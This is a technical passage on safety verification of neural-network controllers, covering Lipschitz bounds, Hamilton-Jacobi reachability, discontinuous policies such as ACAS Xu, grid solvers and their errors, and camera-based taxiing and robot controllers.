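Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use the same quantity to predict how fast a box that encloses all possible states will widen. They measure distance by the largest coordinate, so the matrix measure is the maximum over rows of the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries. The diagonal entry keeps its sign, so damping from the controller lowers the predicted rate. They note that the closed-loop rate is hard to compute for a network with many parameters,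 and offer a simpler upper limit, which is the rate of the system without its controller plus the effect of the control on the velocity times the Lipschitz constant of the network's bounds. This limit is easy to evaluate but again loses the sign of the controller's effect. In the one-state example, it is again 1 + 1 × 1.6 = 2.6. To keep the benefit of damping, an analyst has to bound the derivative of the whole loop, with the network's slopes in place, instead of adding separate bounds for the system and the controller.

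### Estimating the steepness of a network

The simplest estimate of L_π is the product of the norms of the weight matrices. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and ReLU never lengthens a vector. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this product the trivial bound. In the example, both hidden units have input weight 2, so the first matrix has norm √8 ≈ 2.83. The output weights −0.8 and 0.8 give a norm of 1.13. The product is 3.2, twice the true value of L_π, which raises the estimate of L_F to 4.2 and the factor for T = 2 to about 4,400.

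The product is too large because it assumes that the first layer's strongest output is in the direction to which the second layer is most sensitive. Here, the first layer drives both units equally, but the second responds only to the difference between them.

Computing the network's maximum steepness exactly requires finding its steepest facet. The slope on a facet depends on which units are active, and n hidden units have 2ⁿ on-off patterns. The rover network of Lin and colleagues has 256 hidden units, which gives about 10⁷⁷ patterns. Most never occur, but finding the ones that do is a hard search. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound* lists exact methods based on mixed-integer programming or branch and bound, all of which take exponential time in the worst case.

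Semidefinite programs offer a compromise. These are optimization problems in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues, and solvers handle them in polynomial time. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, describes the standard version, LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. LipSDP uses the fact that if a unit's input changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) ≥ 0. The solver finds the smallest γ for which non-negative weights combine these inequalities into a proof that the network's output changes by at most √γ times the change in its input.

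The one-state network is small enough to do by hand. If x changes by δ, both units receive a change of 2δ. Let their outputs change by b₁ and b₂. The control then changes by −0.8(b₁ − b₂), and simple algebra confirms that

2.56δ² − 0.64(b₁ − b₂)² = 1.28[b₁(2δ − b₁) + b₂(2δ − b₂)] + [1.6δ − 0.8(b₁ + b₂)]².

The first bracket on the right is a sum of two unit inequalities, so it is nonnegative, as is the square. The squared change in the control, 0.64(b₁ − b₂)², is therefore at most 2.56δ², and L_π ≤ √2.56 = 1.6. LipSDP finds the true constant here, but in general it finds only an upper bound, because the unit inequalities do not include the offsets that determine which units can be active together.

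*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP's bounds as the least conservative among those with polynomial-time guarantees, but reports that LipSDP has severe difficulties with deep and wide networks. The original LipSDP theorem also allowed weights that couple different units, and other researchers found counterexamples to that version. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids this flaw by using one weight per unit, as in the calculation above.

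Recent work mainly addresses depth, because the matrix in LipSDP grows with every layer. ECLipsE, which *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews, goes through the network one layer at a time and keeps only a fixed number of matrices, so its memory use doesn't grow with depth. Newer variants often give tighter bounds than its fast version, ECLipsE-Fast, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds* concludes that methods in this family still scale much worse than the product of norms.

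Many control policies are well below this limit. The rover network, for example, leads to a moderately sized LipSDP matrix with 260 rows. Image-based controllers are harder, partly because their networks are larger. For TaxiNet, L_π must also account for how much the camera image changes when the aircraft moves, and analyzing the network alone cannot determine this.

Restricting the estimate to a region often helps more than using a better global method. Over a small region, many units stay on or off throughout, so their contribution to the slope is known exactly. In the example, both units are active above 0.5, so the network is flat there and even the simple sum L_x + L_u·L_π gives the correct value of 1. Harapanahalli and colleagues also compute their constants over the region that the enclosing boxes visit, and they divide the boxes where the growth is worst.

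### Where the kinks in V come from

The network can have a crease where V has no kink. In the one-state example, the network has creases at −0.5 and 0.5, but V has kinks at −0.8, 0 and 0.8. Near 0.5, V is 2 − |x|, which has slope −1 on both sides of the crease.

That alone proves little, because a state near 0.5 moves inward and its worst moment is the start, before the network has any influence. A fairer test moves the danger to the centre. Let the failure set be |x| ≤ 0.1, with l(x) = |x| − 0.1, and again let s be the time left. From any start between 0.1 and 0.8, the state moves inward and its lowest margin is the last one. A start x ≤ 0.5 ends at x·e^(−0.6s), so V has slope e^(−0.6s). A start slightly above 0.5 first spends a time ln(0.3/(0.8 − x)) getting to the crease, and, if s is longer than that, ends at

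0.5 e^(−0.6s) [0.3/(0.8 − x)]^0.6.

The slope of this expression at x = 0.5 is 0.5 e^(−0.6s) × 0.6/0.3 = e^(−0.6s), which matches the slope of the other piece, so the two pieces of V join smoothly. The crease affects only the curvature, which is zero below 0.5 and positive above.

The general reason comes from the study of hybrid systems, which switch between several equations of motion. Suppose the velocity is F⁻ just before a surface and F⁺ just after it, and let n be the direction perpendicular to the surface. Two nearby trajectories, separated by a small displacement, reach the surface at slightly different times. As *Salted Fisher Information for Hybrid Systems* (2026) explains, one of them therefore spends a little longer under the old velocity and a little less under the new one, which changes their separation. The saltation matrix describes the change:

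Ξ = I + (F⁺ − F⁻)nᵀ / (n · F⁻).

To first order, the matrix Ξ multiplies the separation before the crossing to give the separation after it. If F⁺ = F⁻, the second term vanishes and Ξ is the identity matrix I. *Saltation Matrices* (Kong, Payne and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a foot lifting off the ground, where the forces do not change abruptly. Similarly, a ReLU policy's slope changes abruptly at a crease but its output doesn't, so F is continuous there and the separation between nearby trajectories does not jump.

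The formula requires trajectories to cross the surface at an angle. If a trajectory only grazes the surface, n · F⁻ is zero and the formula fails. If the field is continuous, V still remains smooth after a brief touch, because a neighbouring trajectory that dips across the crease spends too little time there for the different slope to affect it. A trajectory that runs along a crease can put a kink in V. Consider ẋ₁ = max(0, x₂) with ẋ₂ = 0, and let the failure set be x₁ ≥ 5. Every trajectory that starts with x₂ = 0 stays on the crease for the whole horizon, and V = 5 − x₁ − T·max(0, x₂) at the starting time, which has a kink there. A certifier would look for such kinks where the policy holds the system exactly at a switching point of one of its units. A general-purpose network would do this only by coincidence.

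Most kinks in V come from the minimum in its definition. At the tipping point 0.8 of the original example, the worst moment switches from the start to the end. V is the lower of the margins at those two moments, so its slope changes where they cross. Two equally close obstacles, or two equally harmful disturbance signals, produce kinks in the same way. The kink at 0 comes from the failure function, like the ridge above the runway's centreline. A solver for the fixed-policy equation therefore needs a scheme that handles kinks in V, as for any Hamilton-Jacobi problem, but no special treatment of the kinks in the network.

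### Policies whose output jumps

Some controllers choose from a short list of commands. The best-known example is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes its five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. Its 45 ReLU networks, each with six layers of 50 units, replace a table about a thousand times their size. The networks are continuous, but the argmax that picks the advisory with the best score is not. Where two scores tie, a tiny change in position can switch the advisory from a strong left to a strong right.

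F has no finite Lipschitz constant at such a surface, so the bound on V fails. The effect on V depends on the directions of the velocities on the two sides.

If the velocities on both sides of the surface point through it in the same direction, trajectories cross it and V has a kink there but doesn't jump. For instance, if the speed rises from 1 to 2 at the surface, the saltation matrix is 1 + (2 − 1)/1 = 2, so the distance between two trajectories doubles as they cross. V is therefore twice as sensitive to the starting position before the surface as after it.

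If both velocities point towards the surface, the state arrives and can't leave. The simplest case is the field ẋ = −sign(x), with velocity −1 to the right of zero and +1 to the left. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (Cortés, 2009), a tutorial on such equations, uses this type of field to introduce Filippov solutions. Where the field jumps, Filippov's definition allows any velocity in the convex hull of the field's values arbitrarily close to that state, meaning any weighted average of those values. At x = 0 the hull is the interval from −1 to 1, which contains 0, so the state may remain at zero, as a real system with very fast switching approximately would. Cortés states that a Filippov solution exists from every initial state if the field is measurable and locally bounded, which is true of any advisory system with ordinary dynamics.

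If both velocities point away from the surface, a solution still exists but is no longer unique. Take ẋ = sign(x), with failure at x ≥ 1, horizon T = 2 and l(x) = 1 − x. From a start x > 0 the state moves right at speed 1 and ends at x + 2, so V = −1 − x. From a start x < 0 it moves left, so the margin is smallest at the start and V = 1 − x. V therefore jumps from 1 to −1 as x increases through zero. Two starts on opposite sides of zero have margins that differ by more than 2 however close together they are, so refining the grid does not remove the jump. From x = 0 itself the state can move in either direction, immediately or after waiting at zero for any length of time. A guarantee has to cover the worst of these cases, so V(0) = −1 and zero belongs to the tube.

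If the one-sided Lipschitz condition holds with a finite μ, there is at most one Filippov solution from each initial state. The condition holds for −sign(x) but not for sign(x). Under −sign(x), two states on opposite sides of zero approach each other, so the left-hand side of the condition is negative and μ = 0 suffices. Under sign(x), the states ε and −ε have velocities that differ by 2 and positions that differ by 2ε, so the condition requires 4ε ≤ μ·4ε², which fails for any fixed μ when ε is small enough.

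In more than one dimension the condition is strict. Two nearby states on opposite sides of the surface can differ in almost any direction, including directions nearly parallel to it, so the condition holds only if the jump in velocity is perpendicular to the surface and points back across it. *On the existence, uniqueness and nature of Caratheodory and Filippov solutions* (2012) finds it quite restrictive for systems with two linear modes. An advisory changes only the rate of turn, so its jump lies along the heading axis, but the boundary between two advisories usually depends on position as well. Most advisory boundaries therefore fail the condition, even where aircraft cross them cleanly and only one trajectory exists. *Discontinuous integro-differential equations and sliding mode control* (2025) gives a less demanding test for fields whose trajectories can't slide along the surface, provided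 that the field satisfies the one-sided condition on each side separately.

The theory of the equation also has a gap for policies that jump, because the uniqueness theorem of Hirsch and colleagues requires Lipschitz dynamics. Mathematicians have extended viscosity solutions to discontinuous problems since Ishii's work in 1985, but only for particular classes. *Discontinuous viscosity solutions of first order Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (Bertsch, Smarrazzo and colleagues, 2019) proves uniqueness in one space dimension when the initial function has finitely many jumps and the Hamiltonian depends only on the gradient, whereas a closed loop's Hamiltonian also depends on the state. *Viscosity solutions of Hamilton–Jacobi equations with discontinuous coefficients* proves uniqueness for a class of Hamiltonians that jump in space and time. *On Hamilton Jacobi equations with time measurable Hamiltonians*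 (2026) treats two Hamiltonians that meet at a point on a line. Such work often adds a condition at the junction, because the equations on the two sides don't determine what happens there. The analyst has to supply one in the sign example too, because trajectories leave zero on both sides, so the equation determines V everywhere except at zero.

#### Smoothing the jump

Replacing the jump with a steep line makes the theory apply again but hardly changes V. Let the velocity be 10x, clipped to lie between −1 and 1. F is now Lipschitz with constant 10, and V is continuous. At x = 0 the state never moves, so V = 1. A state that reaches 1 after exactly two seconds spends the first 1.1 seconds growing to 0.1 and the last 0.9 seconds moving from 0.1 to 1 at full speed. It must therefore start at 0.1·e^(−11), about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. V = 0 there, so V falls from 1 to 0 over that distance.

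The Grönwall bound on the Lipschitz constant of V is e^20, about 5 × 10⁸, and V has exactly this slope just to the right of zero. The same bound was far too large for the steep stabilizing network. A steep network makes V steep where trajectories separate, which is likely to happen with a trained controller where it has to steer either left or right around an obstacle.

### A guarantee that holds across the jump

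Where V may jump, an analyst can compute a lower bound on it instead. At each state, they collect all the outputs that the policy produces within some small radius r and let the disturbance choose among them:

H̲(x, ∇V) = min over d, and over u in the convex hull of the nearby outputs, of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

If the control enters the dynamics linearly, as a turn rate does, the expression to minimize is linear in u, so its minimum over the hull lies at one of the outputs. For an advisory system, the computer therefore compares at most five numbers. Where only one advisory occurs nearby, H̲ equals the ordinary fixed-policy Hamiltonian.

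By the one-step argument, a smaller Hamiltonian H can only reduce the value V at each backward time step, and the reduction carries over to all earlier times. In *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025), Choi, Strong and colleagues prove this for a related problem with unknown dynamics. They measure velocities at some states and assume that the velocity at any other state lies in a ball around a measured one, with a radius equal to the Lipschitz constant times the distance between the states. Using the worst velocity in each ball gives a Hamiltonian that never exceeds the true one, so the resulting safe set lies inside the true safe set. No such ball exists at a jump, where the Lipschitz constant is infinite, but the set of nearby outputs can replace it.

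In the sign example, the nearby outputs for states between −r and 0 include both −1 and +1. The gradient is negative, so the worst choice is +1 and these states now count as unsafe. The tube grows from x ≥ 0 to x ≥ −r, but the result no longer depends on the behaviour at the jump. With r = 0.1, it covers every Filippov solution of ẋ = sign(x). It also covers the clipped line, because the line's velocities within 0.1 of zero all lie in the hull.

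Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, apply the same idea to cells instead of balls. They divide the state space into boxes, use a network verifier to find every action the network could choose anywhere in a box, and assume that any of them may occur there. They test the method on the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The grid has 341,523 cells, and the verifier ReluVal found 344,127 cell-action pairs. At most 2,604 cells, fewer than 1 percent, can contain more than one action, and in the rest the over-approximation of the policy adds no extra actions. Checking 100 random points per cell missed one pair, and a single missed action is enough to invalidate a guarantee. ReluVal completed the search in 73 seconds, while Reluplex,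 an older exact solver, took about 16 hours.

Bak and Tran simplified the policy by adding more jumps. They rounded the positions, speeds and heading before passing them to the network, which makes the advisory constant on each cell of states that round to the same values. One run of the network then gives the policy on a whole cell, whatever the network's size or type. The advisory also stays fixed for a second at a time, so each starting state has exactly one trajectory and Filippov solutions aren't needed. A small change in the starting state can still change the advisory and lead to a very different outcome.

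Their program divides the near-collision states, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, into small sets. It traces each set backward one second at a time. Motion under a fixed advisory is linear in the chosen coordinates, so the program can compute the earlier states exactly. It keeps only the states where the network issues that advisory, and stops when none remain or when it reaches a start outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. Over the full range of speeds, it found unsafe starts, usually within a minute, and the original, unrounded networks also failed from these starts. When the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the program proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes.

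That proof doesn't extend to the original networks, whose advisories may differ from the rounded ones near cell edges. The hull would cover these differences but would enlarge the tube. Bak and Tran instead suggest flying the system with the rounding included, so that the proof applies to the actual controller.

One of Bak and Tran's counterexamples for the original networks, a 159-second encounter, involves a different kind of jump. A few seconds before the near-collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right just as the angle to the other aircraft, one of the network's inputs, wraps from −π to π. The two values describe the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. It could affect even a ReLU network with a continuous output, so a check for jumps has to include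 the code that prepares the network's inputs.

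## Solving the equation on a grid

The fixed-policy equation rarely has a closed-form solution, so engineers compute V at the nodes of a grid. The computation needs the network's output only at those nodes, so it works even for a controller with no usable formula, such as a camera followed by an image network. However, it does not account for the network's behavior between nodes.

### From stored outputs to a tube

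The engineer first chooses a box of states and a spacing for each variable. For the taxiing aircraft, Chakraborty and Bansal used offsets from −11 to 11 m, positions from 100 to 250 m along the runway and headings from −28 to 28 degrees. They placed 101 nodes in each direction, spaced 0.22 m, 1.5 m and 0.56 degrees apart. An aircraft that leaves this box sideways has already failed, so the missing values there don't matter, but those past the far end can. At 5 m/s, an aircraft that starts at 210 m reaches the 250 m edge after eight seconds, and over a longer horizon its value depends on how the solver extends the data past that edge, often by linear extrapolation.

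Next, a program runs the policy once at every node and stores the velocity F. The solver then starts from V = l and works backward in time. With one state variable and no disturbance, let h be the spacing, δ the time step, and V_i the current value at node i. Each step computes

V_i(new) = min{ l_i, V_i + δ F_i D_i },

where the slope D_i is (V_{i+1} − V_i)/h if F_i is positive and (V_i − V_{i−1})/h if F_i is negative. The state is about to move towards the neighbour on that side, so the slope on that side is the relevant one. This choice is called upwind differencing. With more state variables, the solver adds one such term for each.

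For the example ẋ = x + π(x), with failure at |x| ≥ 2, we use grid nodes 0.1 apart from −2.5 to 2.5 and time steps of 0.05 seconds. Beyond the tipping point at 0.8, V is linear in x at every time, so the slopes D_i are exact, and each step makes the line steeper by a factor of 1.05. After one second the slope has magnitude 1.05²⁰ = 2.653, whereas the true magnitude is e = 2.718. The computed tube therefore begins at 1.252 instead of 1.241. A start at 1.25 gets a value of +0.006, which marks it as safe, but the true state ends at 2.02, inside the failure set, so the scheme does not guarantee that its errors are conservative.

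The usual check is to refine the grid and compare the results. Halving both the spacing and the time step moves the boundary to 1.247. The change between the two grids is 0.0054 and the remaining error is 0.0055, so the comparison gives a good estimate of the error here.

### Speed sets the time step

For a positive F_i, the update before the minimum with l is

(1 − c)V_i + c V_{i+1}, with c = δF_i/h.

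If c is at most 1, this is a weighted average, and raising a stored value can never lower the result. A scheme with this property is monotone. If c exceeds 1, the weight on V_i is negative and small errors can grow from step to step. The requirement c ≤ 1 means that the state must not travel past the neighbouring node within one step. With several state variables it becomes

δ (|F_1|/h_1 + |F_2|/h_2 + …) ≤ 1 at every node,

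which is known as the CFL condition, after Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy.

For the aircraft with accurate position estimates, the largest sideways speed in the box is about 2.35 m/s, the largest forward speed is 5 m/s, and the steering formula gives a turn rate of at most about 0.37 radians per second. Dividing these by the grid spacings gives 10.7, 3.3 and 38 per second. A step can then last at most 0.019 seconds, so a 20-second horizon takes about 1,050 steps. The turn rate limits the step most, because the heading nodes are close together relative to how fast the heading can change.

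The condition depends on the size of F but not its slope. Two policies with the same largest turn rate allow the same time step, even if one swings from full left to full right within a centimetre. An engineer can therefore set the time step using the actuator's turn-rate limit, without analysing the network.

A disturbance complicates the upwind choice, because the direction of motion at a node may depend on which disturbance is worst. The solver can repeat the upwind step for each extreme disturbance and keep the lowest result. A more common choice is the Lax-Friedrichs scheme, which averages the left and right slopes p⁻ and p⁺ and adds a smoothing term:

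V_i(new) = min{ l_i, V_i + δ[ H(x_i, (p⁻ + p⁺)/2) + (α/2)(p⁺ − p⁻) ] }.

Bokanowski, Falcone and Sahu (2015), in *An efficient filtered scheme for some first order Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations*, give two conditions for this scheme to be monotone: α must be at least the largest |∂H/∂p|, and αδ/h must be at most 1. Under a fixed policy, ∂H/∂p is the velocity, so α is the largest |F| over the grid, including the disturbance's contribution, and the network's slope again does not affect it.

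The smoothing term, called dissipation, spreads V out as diffusion spreads heat, with coefficient αh/2. For the aircraft's offset, this coefficient is about 0.26 m² per second. If the motion neither stretched nor compressed the blur, a kink would spread across roughly 3 m in 20 seconds, which is a lot on a runway 20 m wide. Blurring lowers the ridges of V and raises its valleys. A narrow unsafe region is a valley, so too much dissipation can erase a real failure from the result.

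The network's steepness affects the error instead. Bokanowski and colleagues make two assumptions about the Hamiltonian. One limits how fast H changes with the gradient, which is a limit on speed. The other limits how fast H changes with the state, and for a fixed policy without disturbance the best such limit is

|H(x, p) − H(y, p)| ≤ L_F |p| |x − y|.

A steeper network therefore usually weakens the guarantee on the answer, although the time step stays the same.

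### How accurate the schemes are

For monotone schemes, the classical guarantee is

largest error at any node ≤ C√h,

where C does not depend on the spacing. The result goes back to Crandall and Lions in the 1980s, whom Barles and Jakobsen, in *Error bounds for monotone approximation schemes for parabolic Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations*, credit with the first optimal rates for first-order equations. It holds even where V has kinks. Where V is smooth everywhere, the error shrinks in proportion to h, as it did in the one-state example.

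Because the bound shrinks only with the square root of the spacing, cutting the guaranteed error by a factor of ten requires a spacing a hundred times finer. On a three-dimensional grid, that means a million times as many nodes and a hundred times as many steps. The constant C is rarely known, and for a steep policy it can be very large. In the clipped-line example, where V falls from 1 to 0 within two millionths of a unit, no practical grid would bring the bound below 1. The bound describes how errors shrink as the grid is refined, but it does not give their size on a given grid. Bokanowski and colleagues prove their version for the equation without the l − V entry. Taking the minimum with l keeps a scheme monotone, so there is little reason to expect worse behaviour, but they state that the theorem does not cover their own tests with such an entry.

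Godunov's theorem limits monotone schemes to first-order accuracy, which *Convergence of Adaptive Filtered Schemes for First Order Evolutionary Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (2018) notes is true even for regular solutions. Most reachability software therefore uses non-monotone schemes. Weekly and Bayen (2026) describe the standard method in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*: the fifth-order WENO5 formula for the slopes, a three-stage Runge-Kutta method for the time steps, and Lax-Friedrichs dissipation. WENO5 fits curves through six neighbouring cells and gives more weight to the smoother fits. It blurs V far less than a first-order scheme, but it gives some stored values negative weight, so raising a neighbour's value can lower the result, and the square-root bound no longer applies.

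Weekly and Bayen's description of the classical tools as provably convergent is right for monotone schemes, including the first-order upwind mode in their own solver, but has weaker support for the fifth-order scheme, WENO5. Bokanowski and colleagues report that ENO schemes, from which WENO was developed, have no general proof of convergence to the viscosity solution, and that the convergence proof for a WENO scheme builds on work with restrictive conditions on the mesh. The evidence for WENO5 comes mostly from benchmarks. On a standard pursuit problem with 51 nodes per axis, for example, Weekly and Bayen's solver matches the cell count of Mitchell's reference tube to within 0.04 percent. This is good evidence that the code is correct, but the comparison can't reveal errors caused by the scheme itself, because both solvers use it.

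Filtered schemes recover the guarantee with few drawbacks. At each node, the solver computes a monotone update and a high-order one. It keeps the high-order result if the two differ by at most εδ, and otherwise uses the monotone one. The error is then at most C√h + Tε, however inaccurate the high-order result is. In one test by Bokanowski and colleagues with 640 grid points, a simple centred scheme had an error above 100, while its filtered version had an error of 0.00005. They also tested advection with an obstacle term, which is close to the fixed-policy equation without disturbance. Away from the kinks, the filtered scheme's error was 0.000024, against 0.000069 for a second-order ENO scheme.

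*Filtered schemes for Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (2014) likewise keeps the monotone scheme's convergence proof while using accurate formulas that would be unstable alone. The proof still holds because the general convergence theorem allows a violation of monotonicity that shrinks faster than the time step, as *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* (2022) explains.

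### A fault between the nodes

All these results concern fine enough grids. On a particular grid, the solver can miss part of the policy altogether. To see how, add this bump to the policy in the one-state example:

15[ReLU(x − 0.63) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.65) + ReLU(x − 0.67)].

The bump takes three more hidden units. It is zero up to 0.63, rises to 0.3 at 0.65 and returns to zero at 0.67. It changes the velocity at 0.65 from −0.15, towards the origin, to +0.15, away from it. The state now moves outward between 0.641 and 0.661 and inward just above 0.661, so a trajectory that starts at 0.75 stalls near 0.66 and never reaches the origin.

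On a grid with nodes 0.1 apart, the nearest nodes are 0.6 and 0.7, and the bump is zero at both, so the solver receives the same velocities as before. If the task is to come within 0.1 of the origin in five seconds, the same equation applies with l(x) = |x| − 0.1, and a value of at most 0 now means success. For the start at 0.75, the stored velocities imply arrival after 4.5 seconds and a value of −0.03, but the true value is 0.56.

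Missing the bump doesn't change the original tube, for failure at |x| ≥ 2, because the bump can't carry a state past its own upper edge. It can still cause the computation to miss a collision. If another vehicle will occupy all positions above 0.6 from the fifth second on, the coarse grid shows the start at 0.75 as safe, but the real system is still at 0.66 when the vehicle arrives, so the two collide.

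Refining the grid and comparing the results may not reveal the problem. Grids with spacings of 0.2 and 0.1 both miss the bump, so the difference between their results doesn't show its effect. A spacing of 0.05 happens to put a node at the peak, but the same grid shifted by 0.02 has nodes at 0.62 and 0.67 and misses the bump again. Only a spacing below 0.04 guarantees a node inside the bump, and only a spacing below about 0.02 guarantees a node where the state moves outward.

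An analyst can also run the policy at random states between the nodes and compare its output with the interpolated one, which takes little computation. In the example, 1,000 random points between −2.5 and 2.5 would almost certainly include one inside the bump. A proof, however, requires the Lipschitz constant L_F. With the bump, L_F is 16, so the velocity 0.05 away from a node can differ by 0.8 from the velocity at the node. The inward speeds at 0.6 and 0.7 are only 0.2 and 0.1, so the analyst can't rule out a stall with a grid this coarse. The constant has to come from the network's weights, because the policy's outputs at 0.6 and 0.7 are equal and an estimate from them would give the policy a slope of zero.

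A missed fault does more harm the longer the state stays in it. The bump is the worse case because the state never leaves it. The taxiing aircraft, by contrast, crosses the 1.5 m between two nodes along the runway in 0.3 seconds. Turning at 0.37 radians per second for that long changes its heading by about 6 degrees, which the controller may well correct.

### Two camera-based controllers

Chakraborty and Bansal applied the grid method to two networks that take images as input. For the aircraft, the X-Plane flight simulator rendered a 360-by-200-pixel colour image at each of the million or so nodes, and TaxiNet and the steering formula converted each image into the turn rate stored at that node. The Level Set Toolbox, an established MATLAB package, then solved the equation.

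The tube for the morning had more unsafe states to the right of the centreline than to the left. The camera is on the right wing, so more of the runway is in view when the aircraft is on the left side, and the network locates the aircraft better there.

The tube was also unusually large for starts 110 m along the runway, on the right side with a negative heading. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a trajectory from one of these starts and looked at the images along it. The cause was the painted side marking, which the network had confused with the centreline. To test this, they covered the marking in the images with a patch of runway colour. The aircraft then stayed on the runway from the same start and completed its task.

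Repeating the computation for nine in the evening gave a smaller tube at 110 m than in the morning. This was surprising because vision systems usually do worse in the dark, but the marking was too dim to disrupt the network's estimate. When the morning marking was blended into the night image at different strengths, the error in the estimated offset fell as the marking faded. At 190 m, however, darkness made the centreline itself hard to make out, and starts near the left edge that were safe in the morning became unsafe. A tube computed for one time of day therefore does not guarantee safety at another.

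The second controller drives a wheeled robot through simulated office buildings reconstructed from a Stanford dataset. A modified ResNet-50, a standard image network, takes a camera image, the robot's linear and angular speeds, and the goal, and outputs a waypoint. A planner turns the waypoint into linear and angular accelerations. The five state variables are the robot's two position coordinates, heading, linear speed and angular speed. The grid had 51 × 51 × 21 × 21 × 21 nodes, about 24 million. Chakraborty and Bansal computed the set of states from which the robot comes within 0.3 m of the goal without a collision, and counted all other states as unsafe, including those from which the robot stalls without colliding.

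From the unsafe states, they traced several kinds of failure:

- Near furniture, the robot tried to go around but turned too little, and hit a table corner or the legs of a chair. Starting further back gave a less obstructed view, and from there the robot reached the goal.
- The network proposed waypoints through gaps too narrow for the robot, whose radius is 0.2 m. It was also unreliable in narrow passages that the robot could fit through.
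- In one hallway, the network placed waypoints inside a wall. After the researchers recoloured the wall to match a different one, the waypoints moved to the floor.
- The robot drove into a glass door with a low wooden panel, apparently because the floor was visible through the glass.

These explanations came from people studying images one at a time. The tube shows where to look, but not why the network fails there.

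### Where the savings came from

The aircraft computation took about 6.5 hours, mostly for rendering images and running the network. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a trajectory from every node would have taken 67.5 days. For the robot, they report 6.5 days of computation, including six for images and network outputs. Extrapolating from ten trajectories, they estimate that simulation would have taken about 11,000 days.

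One of the printed figures for the aircraft can't be right. At 6 seconds per run, the stated 10⁵ runs would take about 7 days, not the estimated 67.5. In 67.5 days, about 970,000 runs could be completed, which is close to one per node, so the number of runs should probably read 10⁶. The robot's figures are consistent, since 24 million runs at 40 seconds each take about 11,000 days.

Nearly all of the grid method's speedup comes from rendering each image once and reusing the result, rather than from solving the equation. The grid method took about 23 milliseconds per node on the aircraft, while a simulated run took 6 seconds, enough time for about 260 images at the same rate. This is close to the overall speedup of about 250 times. A simulator could also reuse the stored results. At each step, it would interpolate between the turn rates at the eight nodes around the aircraft's current state,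 without rendering a new image. Simulating from every node would then require 206 million interpolations in place of as many network outputs, and an ordinary computer can finish those interpolations in minutes. For the robot, this would probably take less than the half day left over after rendering.

Simulation with fresh images does have one advantage that the estimate leaves out. It uses the network's actual output between nodes, so it would find a fault like the bump if a trajectory ran into it. The 67.5-day simulation would therefore have given a more faithful answer than the 6.5-hour computation did.

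Chakraborty and Bansal also argue that random simulation is poor at finding rare failures, because they needed 145 runs on average to find one case of the marking failure. That average suggests that roughly 0.7 percent of random starts lead to this failure, or some 7,000 of the grid's nodes. At 6 seconds each, 145 runs take about 15 minutes, so random testing would have found the failure quickly, although someone would still have had to recognize it as a separate problem. The tube's advantage here is that it shows the whole extent of the failure and makes morning and night easy to compare.

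Without a disturbance, simulation from stored outputs is thus enough, and it avoids the dissipation of a grid scheme. Neither of these studies includes a disturbance. Solving the equation is worth the extra computation when there is an adversarial input. Suppose a crosswind can blow at full strength from either side and may change at each of 200 steps. Simulation would then have to cover 2²⁰⁰ extreme wind signals, about 10⁶⁰, from every starting state, while the solver makes one choice per node and step. That choice adds little computation. On a grid of the same size, Lin and colleagues solved the aircraft problem with worst-case estimation errors in at most 2 seconds on a graphics card, using the steering formula in place of the image network.

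An engineer can also combine the two methods by solving the equation from stored outputs and then simulating with fresh images from starting states near the tube's boundary, where errors matter most. A thousand such runs for the aircraft would take less than two hours.

### Bounds for whole cells

Refinement and spot checks make a grid result more credible but don't guarantee that it is sound. In *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) replace the value at each node with lower and upper bounds that hold for every state in a cell. They work in discrete time and let a controller choose among several actions. The method is simpler for a fixed policy because there is no action to choose.

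Let Φ(x) be the state one time step after x under the policy, and let L_Φ be its Lipschitz constant, with distance measured by the largest coordinate. Take a cubic cell with centre c and half-width r. Every state in the cell lands within L_Φ r of Φ(c), in other words inside a box with that half-width. The program lists all the cells that this box touches and computes

lower bound = min{ l(c) − L_l r, the smallest lower bound among those cells },

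upper bound = min{ l(c) + L_l r, the largest upper bound among those cells }.

The program starts from the bounds on l alone and repeats the update. After N rounds, the bounds hold for a horizon of N steps. If the program continues until the bounds stop changing, they hold for an unlimited horizon. A cell with a positive lower bound contains only safe states, and a cell with an upper bound of at most 0 contains only unsafe ones. The program splits any remaining cell in half along its longest side and repeats the process. Counting the undecided cells as unsafe gives a tube that can be too large but never too small.

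This method always accounts for the bump. With a time step of 0.1 seconds and L_F equal to 16, L_Φ is at most e^1.6, about 5. For the cell from 0.6 to 0.7, the centre moves from 0.65 to 0.658, and the box around it extends from 0.41 to 0.91. The box crosses the tipping point at 0.8, so the cell remains undecided for an unlimited horizon. With cells 0.002 wide, the box extends only 0.005 to each side, and the method certifies every state up to about 0.76 as safe. A steep network therefore requires smaller cells with this method, whereas on an ordinary grid it can make the result wrong. The guarantee depends on a valid Lipschitz constant, and a constant estimated from samples could be too small.

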